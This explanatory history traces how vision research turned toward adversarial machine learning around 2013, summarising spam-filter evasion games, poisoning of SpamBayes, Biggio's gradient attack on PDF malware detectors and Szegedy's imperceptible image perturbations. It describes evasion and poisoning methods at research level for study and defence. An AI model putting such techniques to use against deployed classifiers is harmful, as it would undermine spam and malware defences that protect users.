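# How neural network vision research turned from architecture to adversarial machine learning after 2013

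## Image recognition and classifier security before 2013

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems under deliberate attack. It is best known for studying adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The field is now a large part of neural network research. Around 2013, though, most people who built image recognition networks worked on architecture, meaning a network's fixed design (its layers, connections and operations) as opposed to the numbers it learns from data.

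In December 2013, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" showed that tiny, well-chosen changes to an image could make accurate networks misclassify it. This finding began to turn vision research from architecture toward adversarial machine learning. Another group of researchers, mostly in computer security, had by then been attacking spam filters and malware detectors for almost ten years, using much of the same mathematics. The two groups worked largely apart, and they still disagree about who discovered what first.

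### Terms common to both groups

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The input has to be a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 brightness values, and an email can become a list with an entry for each word in a vocabulary, 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier also contains adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest kind, the linear classifier, has one weight for each input number. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products, and returns "spam" if the total exceeds a threshold. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

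Training means choosing the weights. The usual recipe needs a training set of examples with known labels, and a loss, which is a number that is zero when the classifier's answer is right and grows as the answer gets worse. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the recipe as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Training means finding the function $f$, among all those the design allows, with the smallest total loss $\ell$ over the examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ in the training set $S$.

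Neural networks are trained using the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. If the weights are held fixed, the same calculus gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how much the output would change if each pixel got slightly brighter. Researchers trying to understand networks used this second gradient, as did researchers trying to defeat classifiers.

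A norm measures the size of a change to an input. Suppose someone adds 3 to one pixel and 4 to another. The ℓ1 norm of the change is the sum, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4.

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which is labelled data that was not used in training. The standard assumption is that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same source. If future inputs also come from that source, a condition Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, then accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. The estimate gives no guarantee for an input that somebody has chosen because the classifier gets it wrong.

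### Architecture research and the 2012 ImageNet contest

These networks were convolutional, a design that dates from around 1990 and had early success at reading handwritten digits. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a little grid of weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The resulting grid of responses for a filter is called a feature map. Further operations usually follow. A rectifier sets negative responses to zero, max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and contrast normalisation evens out the responses across maps. The network's designer chooses how many layers to use, how large the filters are, how far each filter moves between positions (the stride), and which further operations to include.

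In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, Yann LeCun and two colleagues at New York University tested these choices one by one in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* Rectification and contrast normalisation improved accuracy the most, and two stages of filtering beat one. Surprisingly, a two-stage system with random filters still got almost 63% on Caltech-101, a benchmark of photographs in 101 object categories, so a good part of the performance came from the design rather than from learning the filters. A follow-up by Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016), *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, dates from 2011 but stayed unpublished and went online only five years later. It examined the then popular practice of training filters first on unlabelled images, starting from results suggesting that this added little once the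 right nonlinear operations were in place.

An annual competition settled the direction of the field. Programs in it sorted pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012; reprinted in a magazine in 2017) described the network now called AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers (in which every unit takes input from every unit below), 650,000 units and 60 million weights. On the 2010 edition of the competition, with 1.2 million training images, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. Its top-5 error, the usual measure of how often the right label is missing from a program's five best guesses, was 17.0%.

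*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports that the winning convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. (Many later papers quote 15.3%, the result of a variant that included networks trained on a larger ImageNet release.) Zeiler and Fergus attribute the revival of convolutional networks to much larger labelled datasets, graphics processors fast enough to train very large models, and better regularisation, especially dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

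A gap of almost ten percentage points was enormous by the standards of the contest. The contest measured i.i.d. test error, and researchers in this field had little reason to measure anything else, because the people who took ImageNet's photographs weren't trying to make a program fail.

### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers worried that they could not explain why the networks worked. Zeiler and Fergus called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and complained that without such an understanding, improving the networks came down to trial and error.

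The first layer was easy enough, since its filters are small patches of pixels and anyone can print them. For the units above it, researchers looked for the images that excited them most. Quoc Le and colleagues used two versions of the idea in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), where they had found a unit that seemed to respond to faces. One version is a search: run the whole test set through the network and keep the pictures with the strongest response. The other is an optimisation. Write $f(x; W, H)$ for the response of the unit to an input $x$, with the learned parameters $W$ and $H$ held fixed, and solve

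$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} f(x; W, H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\|_2 = 1$$

Without the constraint, one could raise the response just by scaling up the pixel values. Le and colleagues followed the gradient with respect to the input, rescaling the image to length 1 as they went. Both methods produced faces, but Le and colleagues also noted that the strongest test images may fit noise and that the optimisation can get stuck at a local optimum. Zeiler and Fergus added that the optimisation needs a careful starting point and yields a single ideal stimulus, without showing how far an image can depart from it before the unit stops responding.

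Zeiler and Fergus's own method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, runs a trained network backwards from one chosen response. They put an image through the network, pick one response in one layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they undo the layer's operations in reverse order. Max pooling has no true inverse because it discards everything except the largest value, so they record where each maximum was on the forward pass, in records they call switches, and put the value back in that spot on the way back. Next they apply the rectifier again, to keep the signal positive, and then the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating this layer by layer leads back to the pixels, and the result looks like a fragment of the original picture in which the parts that caused the response stand out.

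"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" showed projections of each feature map's nine strongest activations next to the image patches that produced them. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to junctions of edges and colours, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh and to text, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in varying poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map had nothing obvious in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

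Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the architecture. In a network of AlexNet's design, the first-layer filters had a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns, with hardly anything in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely, which they traced to the stride of 4. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and cut the stride to 2, which removed the artefacts and improved classification.

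In two further experiments in the paper, Zeiler and Fergus altered the input and measured how the network's output changed. In the first, they slid a grey square across a photograph. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". They took this as evidence that the network locates the object and doesn't rely only on the surroundings. In the second, they gradually shifted, enlarged and rotated five images. Small transformations changed the first layer's responses drastically and the top layer's much less. The final output was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but in general not under rotation. Both experiments used changes chosen without reference to the network, so they left open how the output would respond to the worst small change. A reader in 2013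 could still reasonably have concluded that a small change to a picture makes a small change to the answer.

Later writers were more critical of the visualisations. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), found that the deconvnet did not always work well in networks without max pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their own network. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), Isma Hadji and Richard Wildes named subjectivity as a major limitation of the approach, since the inventors of a method typically interpret its pictures themselves. The change of filter size has stronger support than the claims about dog-face detectors because it was tested with a numerical measure.

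### Spam filtering as a game

Security researchers began by questioning an assumption that vision researchers had no reason to doubt, that data are drawn at random from a fixed source. Spammers study a filter or probe it, then rewrite their messages to get past it.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between a classifier and an adversary as a formal game. Classifier learns a rule from training data, and Adversary may then modify the malicious messages in the test data. Each change lowers Adversary's utility, and each malicious message that gets through raises it. A spammer stops when further changes would outweigh the benefit of getting the message through, for instance because it would no longer sell anything. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished this from concept drift, the ordinary tendency of data to change over time. Methods for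 drift allow the source of the data to change, but not as a function of the classifier.

In principle, one could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Computing one is infeasible in general because the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features, so Dalvi and colleagues studied a single exchange of moves. Classifier begins with naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and blocks a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. Adversary finds the easiest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but quick to solve approximately. Classifier then replies with a filter that accounts for this attack. For each incoming message,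 it works out which spam messages the optimal attack would have turned into that message, and adds their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam.

The experiment compared a naive Bayes spam filter with one that anticipated attacks, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Without an attack, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. The defence helped less when the attacker could only swap words for synonyms. In that case, naive Bayes missed 408 and the other filter missed 164.

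The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but it depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the attacker knows the filter completely, and the attacker believes that the defender hasn't noticed the attack. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. The prepared filter kept outperforming plain naive Bayes, but in the word-adding game its performance swung back and forth between two values. The filter came to treat the innocent words that spammers used as camouflage as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became innocent and useful again.

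Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the idea that a spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. It starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and looks for a version of its advertisement that gets through with as few altered words as possible. For linear classifiers on continuous inputs, Lowd and Meek proved that a modest number of queries is enough to estimate every weight. The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need to decide this. The algorithm starts from the message that gets through and undoes the changes that separate it from the advertisement one at a time,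 or swaps two changes for one, as long as the result still gets through. It provably ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek tested their attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. An attacker who knew only the 1,000 most common English words in that mail needed a median of 34 word changes to get past a naive Bayes filter and 12 to get past a maximum entropy filter, using roughly 25,000 and 10,000 queries (test emails) respectively. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the changes fell to 23 and 10, but the queries rose above 100,000. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. The attack needed many queries, but Lowd and Meek had designed it for ease of proof and expected that someone with knowledge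 of spam could manage with far fewer.

Biggio and Roli (2017) report in *Wild Patterns*, their history of a field in which they took part, that spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where word filters could not find it. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. They were thus altering images to defeat software about eight years before vision researchers took an interest, though they did not compute the noise from the model it was meant to fool.

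### A classification of attacks, and a name

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. An attack is causative if it tampers with the training data, and exploratory if it only probes the trained system. It is targeted if one particular input has to get through, and indiscriminate if any will do. It violates integrity if harmful inputs pass as harmless, and availability if it causes so many false positives and false negatives that the owner switches the system off. The spam attacks described by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek are exploratory integrity attacks. Later writers call attacks on test inputs "evasion" and attacks on training data "poisoning."

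The scheme borrowed from cryptography the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. It also connected the new work to older theory by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who had shown in the early 1990s that a learning algorithm can in general keep its error rate to 10% only if an attacker controls no more than about 9% of its training data.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter that scores words by how often they appear in spam. The attacker sends spam containing an entire dictionary. After training on these messages, the filter treats every ordinary word as slightly more likely to be spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. A small percentage of such messages among 10,000 was enough to do serious damage. The spammer wants the user to turn the filter off, and a user who keeps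 losing legitimate mail probably will.

Huang and colleagues used their title as the name of an emerging field, "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". They added privacy to the list of things an attacker can violate, since an attacker might use a system's answers to extract confidential training data. They also modeled the contest as a sequence of moves. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the test data. Training and testing happen only after these choices, so any accuracy figure depends on what the attacker was allowed to do.

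Biggio and Roli's list of the field's workshops includes a 2007 workshop on adversarial environments at NIPS, the main conference for neural networks, and a regular workshop on artificial intelligence and security. Security researchers and neural network researchers had therefore attended the same conference, but the security researchers' examples were emails, network packets and computer worms.

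### The gradient attack of 2013

The work closest to the later adversarial examples appeared in 2013, some months before the December paper. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, was a conference paper that went online as a preprint in 2017. They sought a way to attack nonlinear classifiers, since earlier evasion methods covered only linear ones and a somewhat wider "convex-inducing" class.

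Their classifier computes a score $g(x)$ and calls the input malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker has a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

If the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, $\hat{g}$ is its score function. Otherwise $\hat{g}$ is the score function of a surrogate classifier that the attacker trains on similar data, if possible with labels obtained by querying the real system. The distance $d$ represents the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer alters, and $d_{\max}$ is the limit on that effort, such as the number of words the spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. Biggio and colleagues minimise the score, whereas earlier attackers stopped just across the boundary, because a defender can catch samples that barely cross it by moving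 the threshold slightly.

The algorithm is gradient descent on the input. Each iteration computes the gradient of the score with respect to $x$, takes a small step against it, and projects the point back to the permitted region if it is more than $d_{\max}$ from $x^0$. It stops when the score no longer falls. The method requires only a gradient from the classifier. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. For a support vector machine, which scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples, it is a weighted sum of the gradients of the similarity function. For a neural network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the gradient.

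There is a catch. Far from any real data, a classifier's score can take almost any shape, because nothing in training pinned it down there, and the descent may come to rest on a plateau that still counts as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, which they call mimicry:

$$F(x) = \hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ legitimate samples $x_i$, and $k$ is a bump function of width $h$ that is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$. Minimising $F$ pulls the attack towards regions where legitimate samples are common. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this pull, and when $\lambda = 0$ the attack depends only on the score.

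The first experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. A linear support vector machine, trained on 100 images, had to tell a 3 from a 7. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and could change the grey levels, which run from 0 to 255 for each pixel, by a total of 5,000 in the ℓ1 norm, or about six per pixel on average. Without mimicry, the classifier's score dropped fast, and it reliably took the altered 3 for a 7 although the image looked only faintly like one. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image was a visible blend of the two digits. The result without mimicry is stranger because the classifier's label did not match the image's appearance. Biggio and colleagues explained that the attack had made the sample sufficiently unlike a 3.

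Biggio and colleagues' serious test was detecting malware in PDF files. They used counts of about 100 structural keywords as features and split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files evenly into training and test sets five times. An attacker can easily add an object to a PDF but can hardly delete one without breaking the file, so the counts could only go up, and $d_{\max}$ was the number of keywords added, from 0 to 50. They set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

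Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine. Because its gradient never changes, the attack repeatedly added the same keyword (usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files) until it reached the permitted maximum, then moved to the next. A support vector machine with a nonlinear similarity function was somewhat harder to evade. Attackers with a surrogate trained on only 100 samples did nearly as well as attackers with full knowledge.

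The neural networks at first looked much more robust than they were, because the attack followed a gradient that was often too small for the descent to begin. The gradient contains the factor $g(x)(1 - g(x))$, where $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so for a file that the network rates 0.999 malicious, the factor is about 0.001 and the gradient nearly vanishes. When Biggio and colleagues switched mimicry on, the attack had a direction to follow and succeeded far more often. The network was little harder to fool than its rivals, if at all. These were small networks with a single hidden layer, and they read keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or photographs.

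As a defence, they suggested classifiers that draw a tighter boundary around legitimate data and treat anything in an empty region as suspicious. An attacker would then have to make a malicious file resemble legitimate ones, which may be impossible if the file must also contain a working exploit. They also suggested generating attack samples and adding them to the training set. They expected both defences to cause more false alarms.

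## The December 2013 paper that named adversarial examples

Seven researchers from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook wrote the December paper to find out what trained networks had learned, whereas Biggio's group had wanted to get malware past a detector. Among them were Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, and Rob Fergus, who had just published the deconvnet with Matthew Zeiler. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a single unit in a high layer seems no more meaningful than a random mixture of units, and that an almost invisible change to a photograph can make a good network give any answer one chooses.

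Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version on 21 December 2013 and the fourth in February 2014. The paper was on the 2014 programme of ICLR, then a new conference on neural networks, so many later writers date it to 2014.

### How Szegedy came upon the effect

Christian Szegedy dates the discovery of the second effect to 2011 in an interview with Scale AI, *Christian Szegedy*, and says he then set the examples aside for more than a year, or almost two. He and his manager planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was too lazy to publish it. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Other people dropped out, some because their material wasn't interesting enough, and what remained was mostly about adversarial examples. The paper uses the earlier title as the heading of the section that describes the attack.

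According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team was trying to visualise what a network relies on, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network change its answer. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the altered pictures looked almost exactly like the originals.

The 2011 date rests on Szegedy's memory. Ian Goodfellow, another of the seven authors, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that his own earliest record of the work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, in whose Montreal group he did his doctorate. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the experiments on it can't be older than that, and whatever Szegedy had in 2011 came from another network.

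### Single units and random directions

The first finding is about the method that Le and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus had used to interpret units, which was to collect the images that excite a unit most. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of responses in one layer when the network looks at image $x$, and let $I$ be a set of images that the network did not see in training. The usual search is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

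The angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up". The list $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so the formula simply reads off the response of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a list of random numbers $v$:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

This version scores each image by a random mixture of the responses of all the units in the layer, which is equivalent to measuring how far the image lies along a random direction in the space of responses. If the network represented concepts in individual units, the images that score highest on a random mixture should seem unrelated.

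Single units were no more interpretable than random directions in activation space, which are random combinations of units. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the test images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left or a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, using ImageNet's validation images, the top images for single units showed white flowers, or round green and yellow objects. Those for random directions showed white dogs, or dogs with brown heads.

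Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of responses as a whole and that its individual coordinates have no special status. This cast doubt on a popular conjecture that networks disentangle the causes of variation in images and give each its own unit. The paper cited a similar result for language by Tomas Mikolov and others, who represented words as lists of numbers and found that directions in that space corresponded to relations between words. Rotating such a space preserves all of those relations but makes every coordinate a mixture of the old ones.

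The earlier observations can still be true, and Le's face unit may well respond to faces. But these results weaken the inference that the unit is dedicated to faces, since a random mixture of units might have looked just as specialised.

The evidence, however, is a few rows of pictures and a judgement that they look alike. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later published the slides. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he objected that people are very good at finding a theme in anything. In a 2009 experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. Shalizi asked how much meaning people would read into an equally large set of randomly chosen images, a control that the 2013 paper lacks.

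If people would also see a theme in random images, then the white dogs are weak evidence that random directions mean something, and the white flowers are equally weak evidence that single units do. Ryan Tibshirani, a member of the reading group, suggested that the images for single units might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they judged only whether each set looked meaningful, not how strongly. Shalizi thought the finding mattered little for engineering and, if anything, vindicated the connectionists of the early 1990s, who had always held that networks spread a concept over many units. Years later, researchers studying what networks represent returned to the question of units and directions.

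### The search for the smallest change

The second finding contradicts the assumption that a deep network works on images very close to its training images, where a tiny change can't turn a car into something else. This seemed so natural that few people had stated it. Researchers valued deep networks because they also generalise far from their training images. A network may recognise a car from a new angle, for instance, though the new picture differs from every old one in nearly every pixel. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that arguments about such distant images take success on the nearby ones for granted.

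To test this, take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ whose $m$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and any wrong label $l$. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving the problem exactly is hard, because $f$ returns a label, and a label gives no hint of which way to move until it suddenly flips. So they replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss, which is smooth and gets smaller as the network becomes more confident in $l$:

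$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change to the image is penalised. A high value keeps the change small but may not produce the target label, while a low value produces the label with a larger change than necessary. The procedure tries different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that produces the label. For each value, it solves the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that follows the gradient and uses its recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The answer would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the answer is an approximation, and the true smallest change may be smaller than the one found.

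Biggio and colleagues had also followed a gradient with respect to the input, but they limited how far the sample could move and lowered the score as much as possible within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the label and made the movement as small as possible. The methods differ because their aims differ. A spammer who can change twenty words has no reason to stop at three, whereas someone studying a network's stability wants to find the smallest change that alters its output.

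They say that the search succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. The best-known pictures come from AlexNet. They include a series of ordinary photographs, each correctly classified, next to altered copies that AlexNet labels "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues stress that they chose the examples at random and didn't select the good ones afterwards. They measured the size of a change by its root mean square over the $n$ pixel values,

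$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

and over 64 examples the average was 0.006508. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is less than two grey levels per pixel. To make the changes visible in print, they had to magnify them tenfold.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked the very large network that Le and colleagues had trained on YouTube images without labels. They added a car detector on top of its features and altered pictures of cars until the detector missed them. This showed that the effect also occurred outside AlexNet, even when a network had learned its features without labels.

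### Random noise and transfer between networks

The comparison with random noise shows that not just any disturbance would have made these networks fail. Szegedy and colleagues trained six small classifiers on MNIST. Three were linear, with increasing weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth classified the output of an autoencoder, a layer that learns by reconstructing its own input. For each classifier, they distorted the training images until it misclassified all of them. The two networks with hidden layers needed an average distortion of only 0.058 and 0.065.

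Gaussian noise of size 0.1, which is considerably larger, didn't cause either network to make any errors. Noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images. With noise of size 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, a person can hardly read the digits, but the accuracy was still 51%.

Geometry explains the gap. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and only movement towards a decision boundary can change its label. Gaussian noise moves the point a little in every dimension, but its component in any one chosen direction is typically about as large as the noise in a single pixel, so about 0.3 for noise of size 0.3. An adversarial change of 0.06 per pixel has a total length of $0.06 \times \sqrt{784}$, or about 1.7, and the optimiser directs all of it towards the boundary.

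Next they gave the images made for one classifier to the others. The other classifiers often misclassified them too, which suggests that the weak spots were not accidents of a particular training run, but the error rate depended heavily on the pair. Images made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while images made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time. Both networks had classified the original images perfectly. Images made for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fooled the two networks nearly half the time, but their distortion was 0.14, more than twice that of the images made for the networks. Images made for the linear classifier with the weakest decay fooled them 2% and 3.9% of the time. A few of the high error rates are not evidence of transfer. For example, the linear classifier with the strongest decay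 got 22.7% of one set made for another classifier wrong, but it had already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong.

All six classifiers had learned from the same images, which may have been why they shared weak spots. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, whose hidden layers differed in size, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Then they made adversarial versions of the test images for each network. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong.

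| Change to the test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, average size 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, average size 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
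| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest successful changes transferred only weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data. Network C got 5.9% of the images altered to fool network A wrong, against 2.4% with random noise of about the same size. When the same changes were enlarged by two thirds, C's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. The direction of a change therefore transfers much better than its exact size, probably because the smallest successful change moves an image only just across the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place.

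The paper's pictures show invisible changes to photographs, made to fool AlexNet. The transfer figures in its tables come from small networks without convolutions that classify digits, where a change of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels and shows up as faint smudging. Szegedy and colleagues said that they had no MNIST results for convolutional networks yet, but that first trials on AlexNet gave them reason to expect similar behaviour. In December 2013 nobody had shown with measurements that an invisible change made to fool one large photograph classifier would also fool another.

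### Bounds on each layer, and a first attempt at a cure

Szegedy and colleagues then asked where in the network a small change grows into a large one. For each layer $k$ they looked for a constant $L_k$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

for every input $x$ and every change $r$. This means that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L_k$. For the whole network, the maximum stretch is at most the product of the constants. Rectifiers and max pooling never stretch a difference, so it is enough to find the most that each layer's weights can stretch one, which is a standard calculation (the largest singular value of the weight matrix).

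For AlexNet, the bound was 2.75 in the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 in the other four, and between 3 and 4 in the fully connected layers. A change to the input can therefore start growing in the first layer. The product of the eight bounds is almost 800,000.

That number is only an upper bound, and actual images may come nowhere near it, because the worst direction for one layer is unlikely to become the worst direction for the next. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but they suggested penalizing the bounds during training because sufficiently small ones would rule such examples out. They also admitted that the analysis doesn't explain transfer. Shalizi found the analysis "not very persuasive" because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while the puzzle is about what happens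 near real images.

Their other remedy was to train on the adversarial examples, which Biggio and colleagues had also suggested that year. Szegedy and colleagues described this as related to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding training examples that a model gets wrong and giving them more weight. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones made against the current network, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for the same network with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout.

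Training on altered input images alone brought no improvement. Szegedy and colleagues also had to make adversarial versions of each layer's output, keep a separate pool for each layer, and use it to train the layers above. The examples for the higher layers seemed to help the most. Later versions of the method mostly dropped this layer-by-layer approach.

The 1.2% error rate is for unaltered test images. The researchers used the attack to train a network to read digits more accurately, but they did not report how well the retrained network withstood a new attack. Shalizi wondered whether the training had removed the adversarial examples or only moved them.

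Szegedy and colleagues ended the paper by asking how a network can do well on new images when nearly every one of them has an image right beside it that the network gets wrong. They guessed that these "adversarial negatives", as they called them at this point, might be extremely rare and yet everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. In Shalizi's reading group, Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could get every member of such a set wrong without affecting its error rate.

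The analogy is helpful but can't be literally true, because a network's output changes continuously with its input, as the finite bounds in the paper's own analysis imply. If the network classifies one altered photograph as "ostrich" by a clear margin, it also classifies every image close enough to that one as "ostrich". The errors therefore fill regions with some volume, which random noise hardly ever hits. The guess started an argument about the causes of these errors that continued for much of the next few years.

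### Why the second finding drew the attention

When ICLR (2024) honoured the paper ten years later, the program chairs described only the second finding. The paper is now rarely remembered for the first.

To explain the timing, Goodfellow writes that before about 2013, machine learning struggled even on test data from the same source as its training data. Mistakes were so common that nobody found it interesting that a person could produce another. Once networks began to match human scores on several standard tests, an error on a picture that looked perfectly normal became strange. Goodfellow had made the same point in an earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, writing that researchers used to be "more surprised when object recognition worked than when it didn't".

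He is skeptical of the human-level scores. People do badly on some ImageNet classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog that few of them have heard of, and test photographs are tidier than everyday ones. A leading vision system gave his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag a single tag, "material". But his argument depends only on researchers having come to expect right answers.

Timing must be part of the story, but it doesn't explain why Biggio's paper, published some months earlier, drew so little attention from the same people. Linear classifiers and small networks had been good at MNIST digits for years. On images, Biggio and colleagues had fooled only a linear digit classifier, and with visible changes. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet, the network that had just transformed the field, with changes nobody could see. Goodfellow (2016), then a researcher at OpenAI, drew the same contrast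 in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley. His timeline lists Biggio's work as "fool neural nets" and Szegedy's as "fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly".

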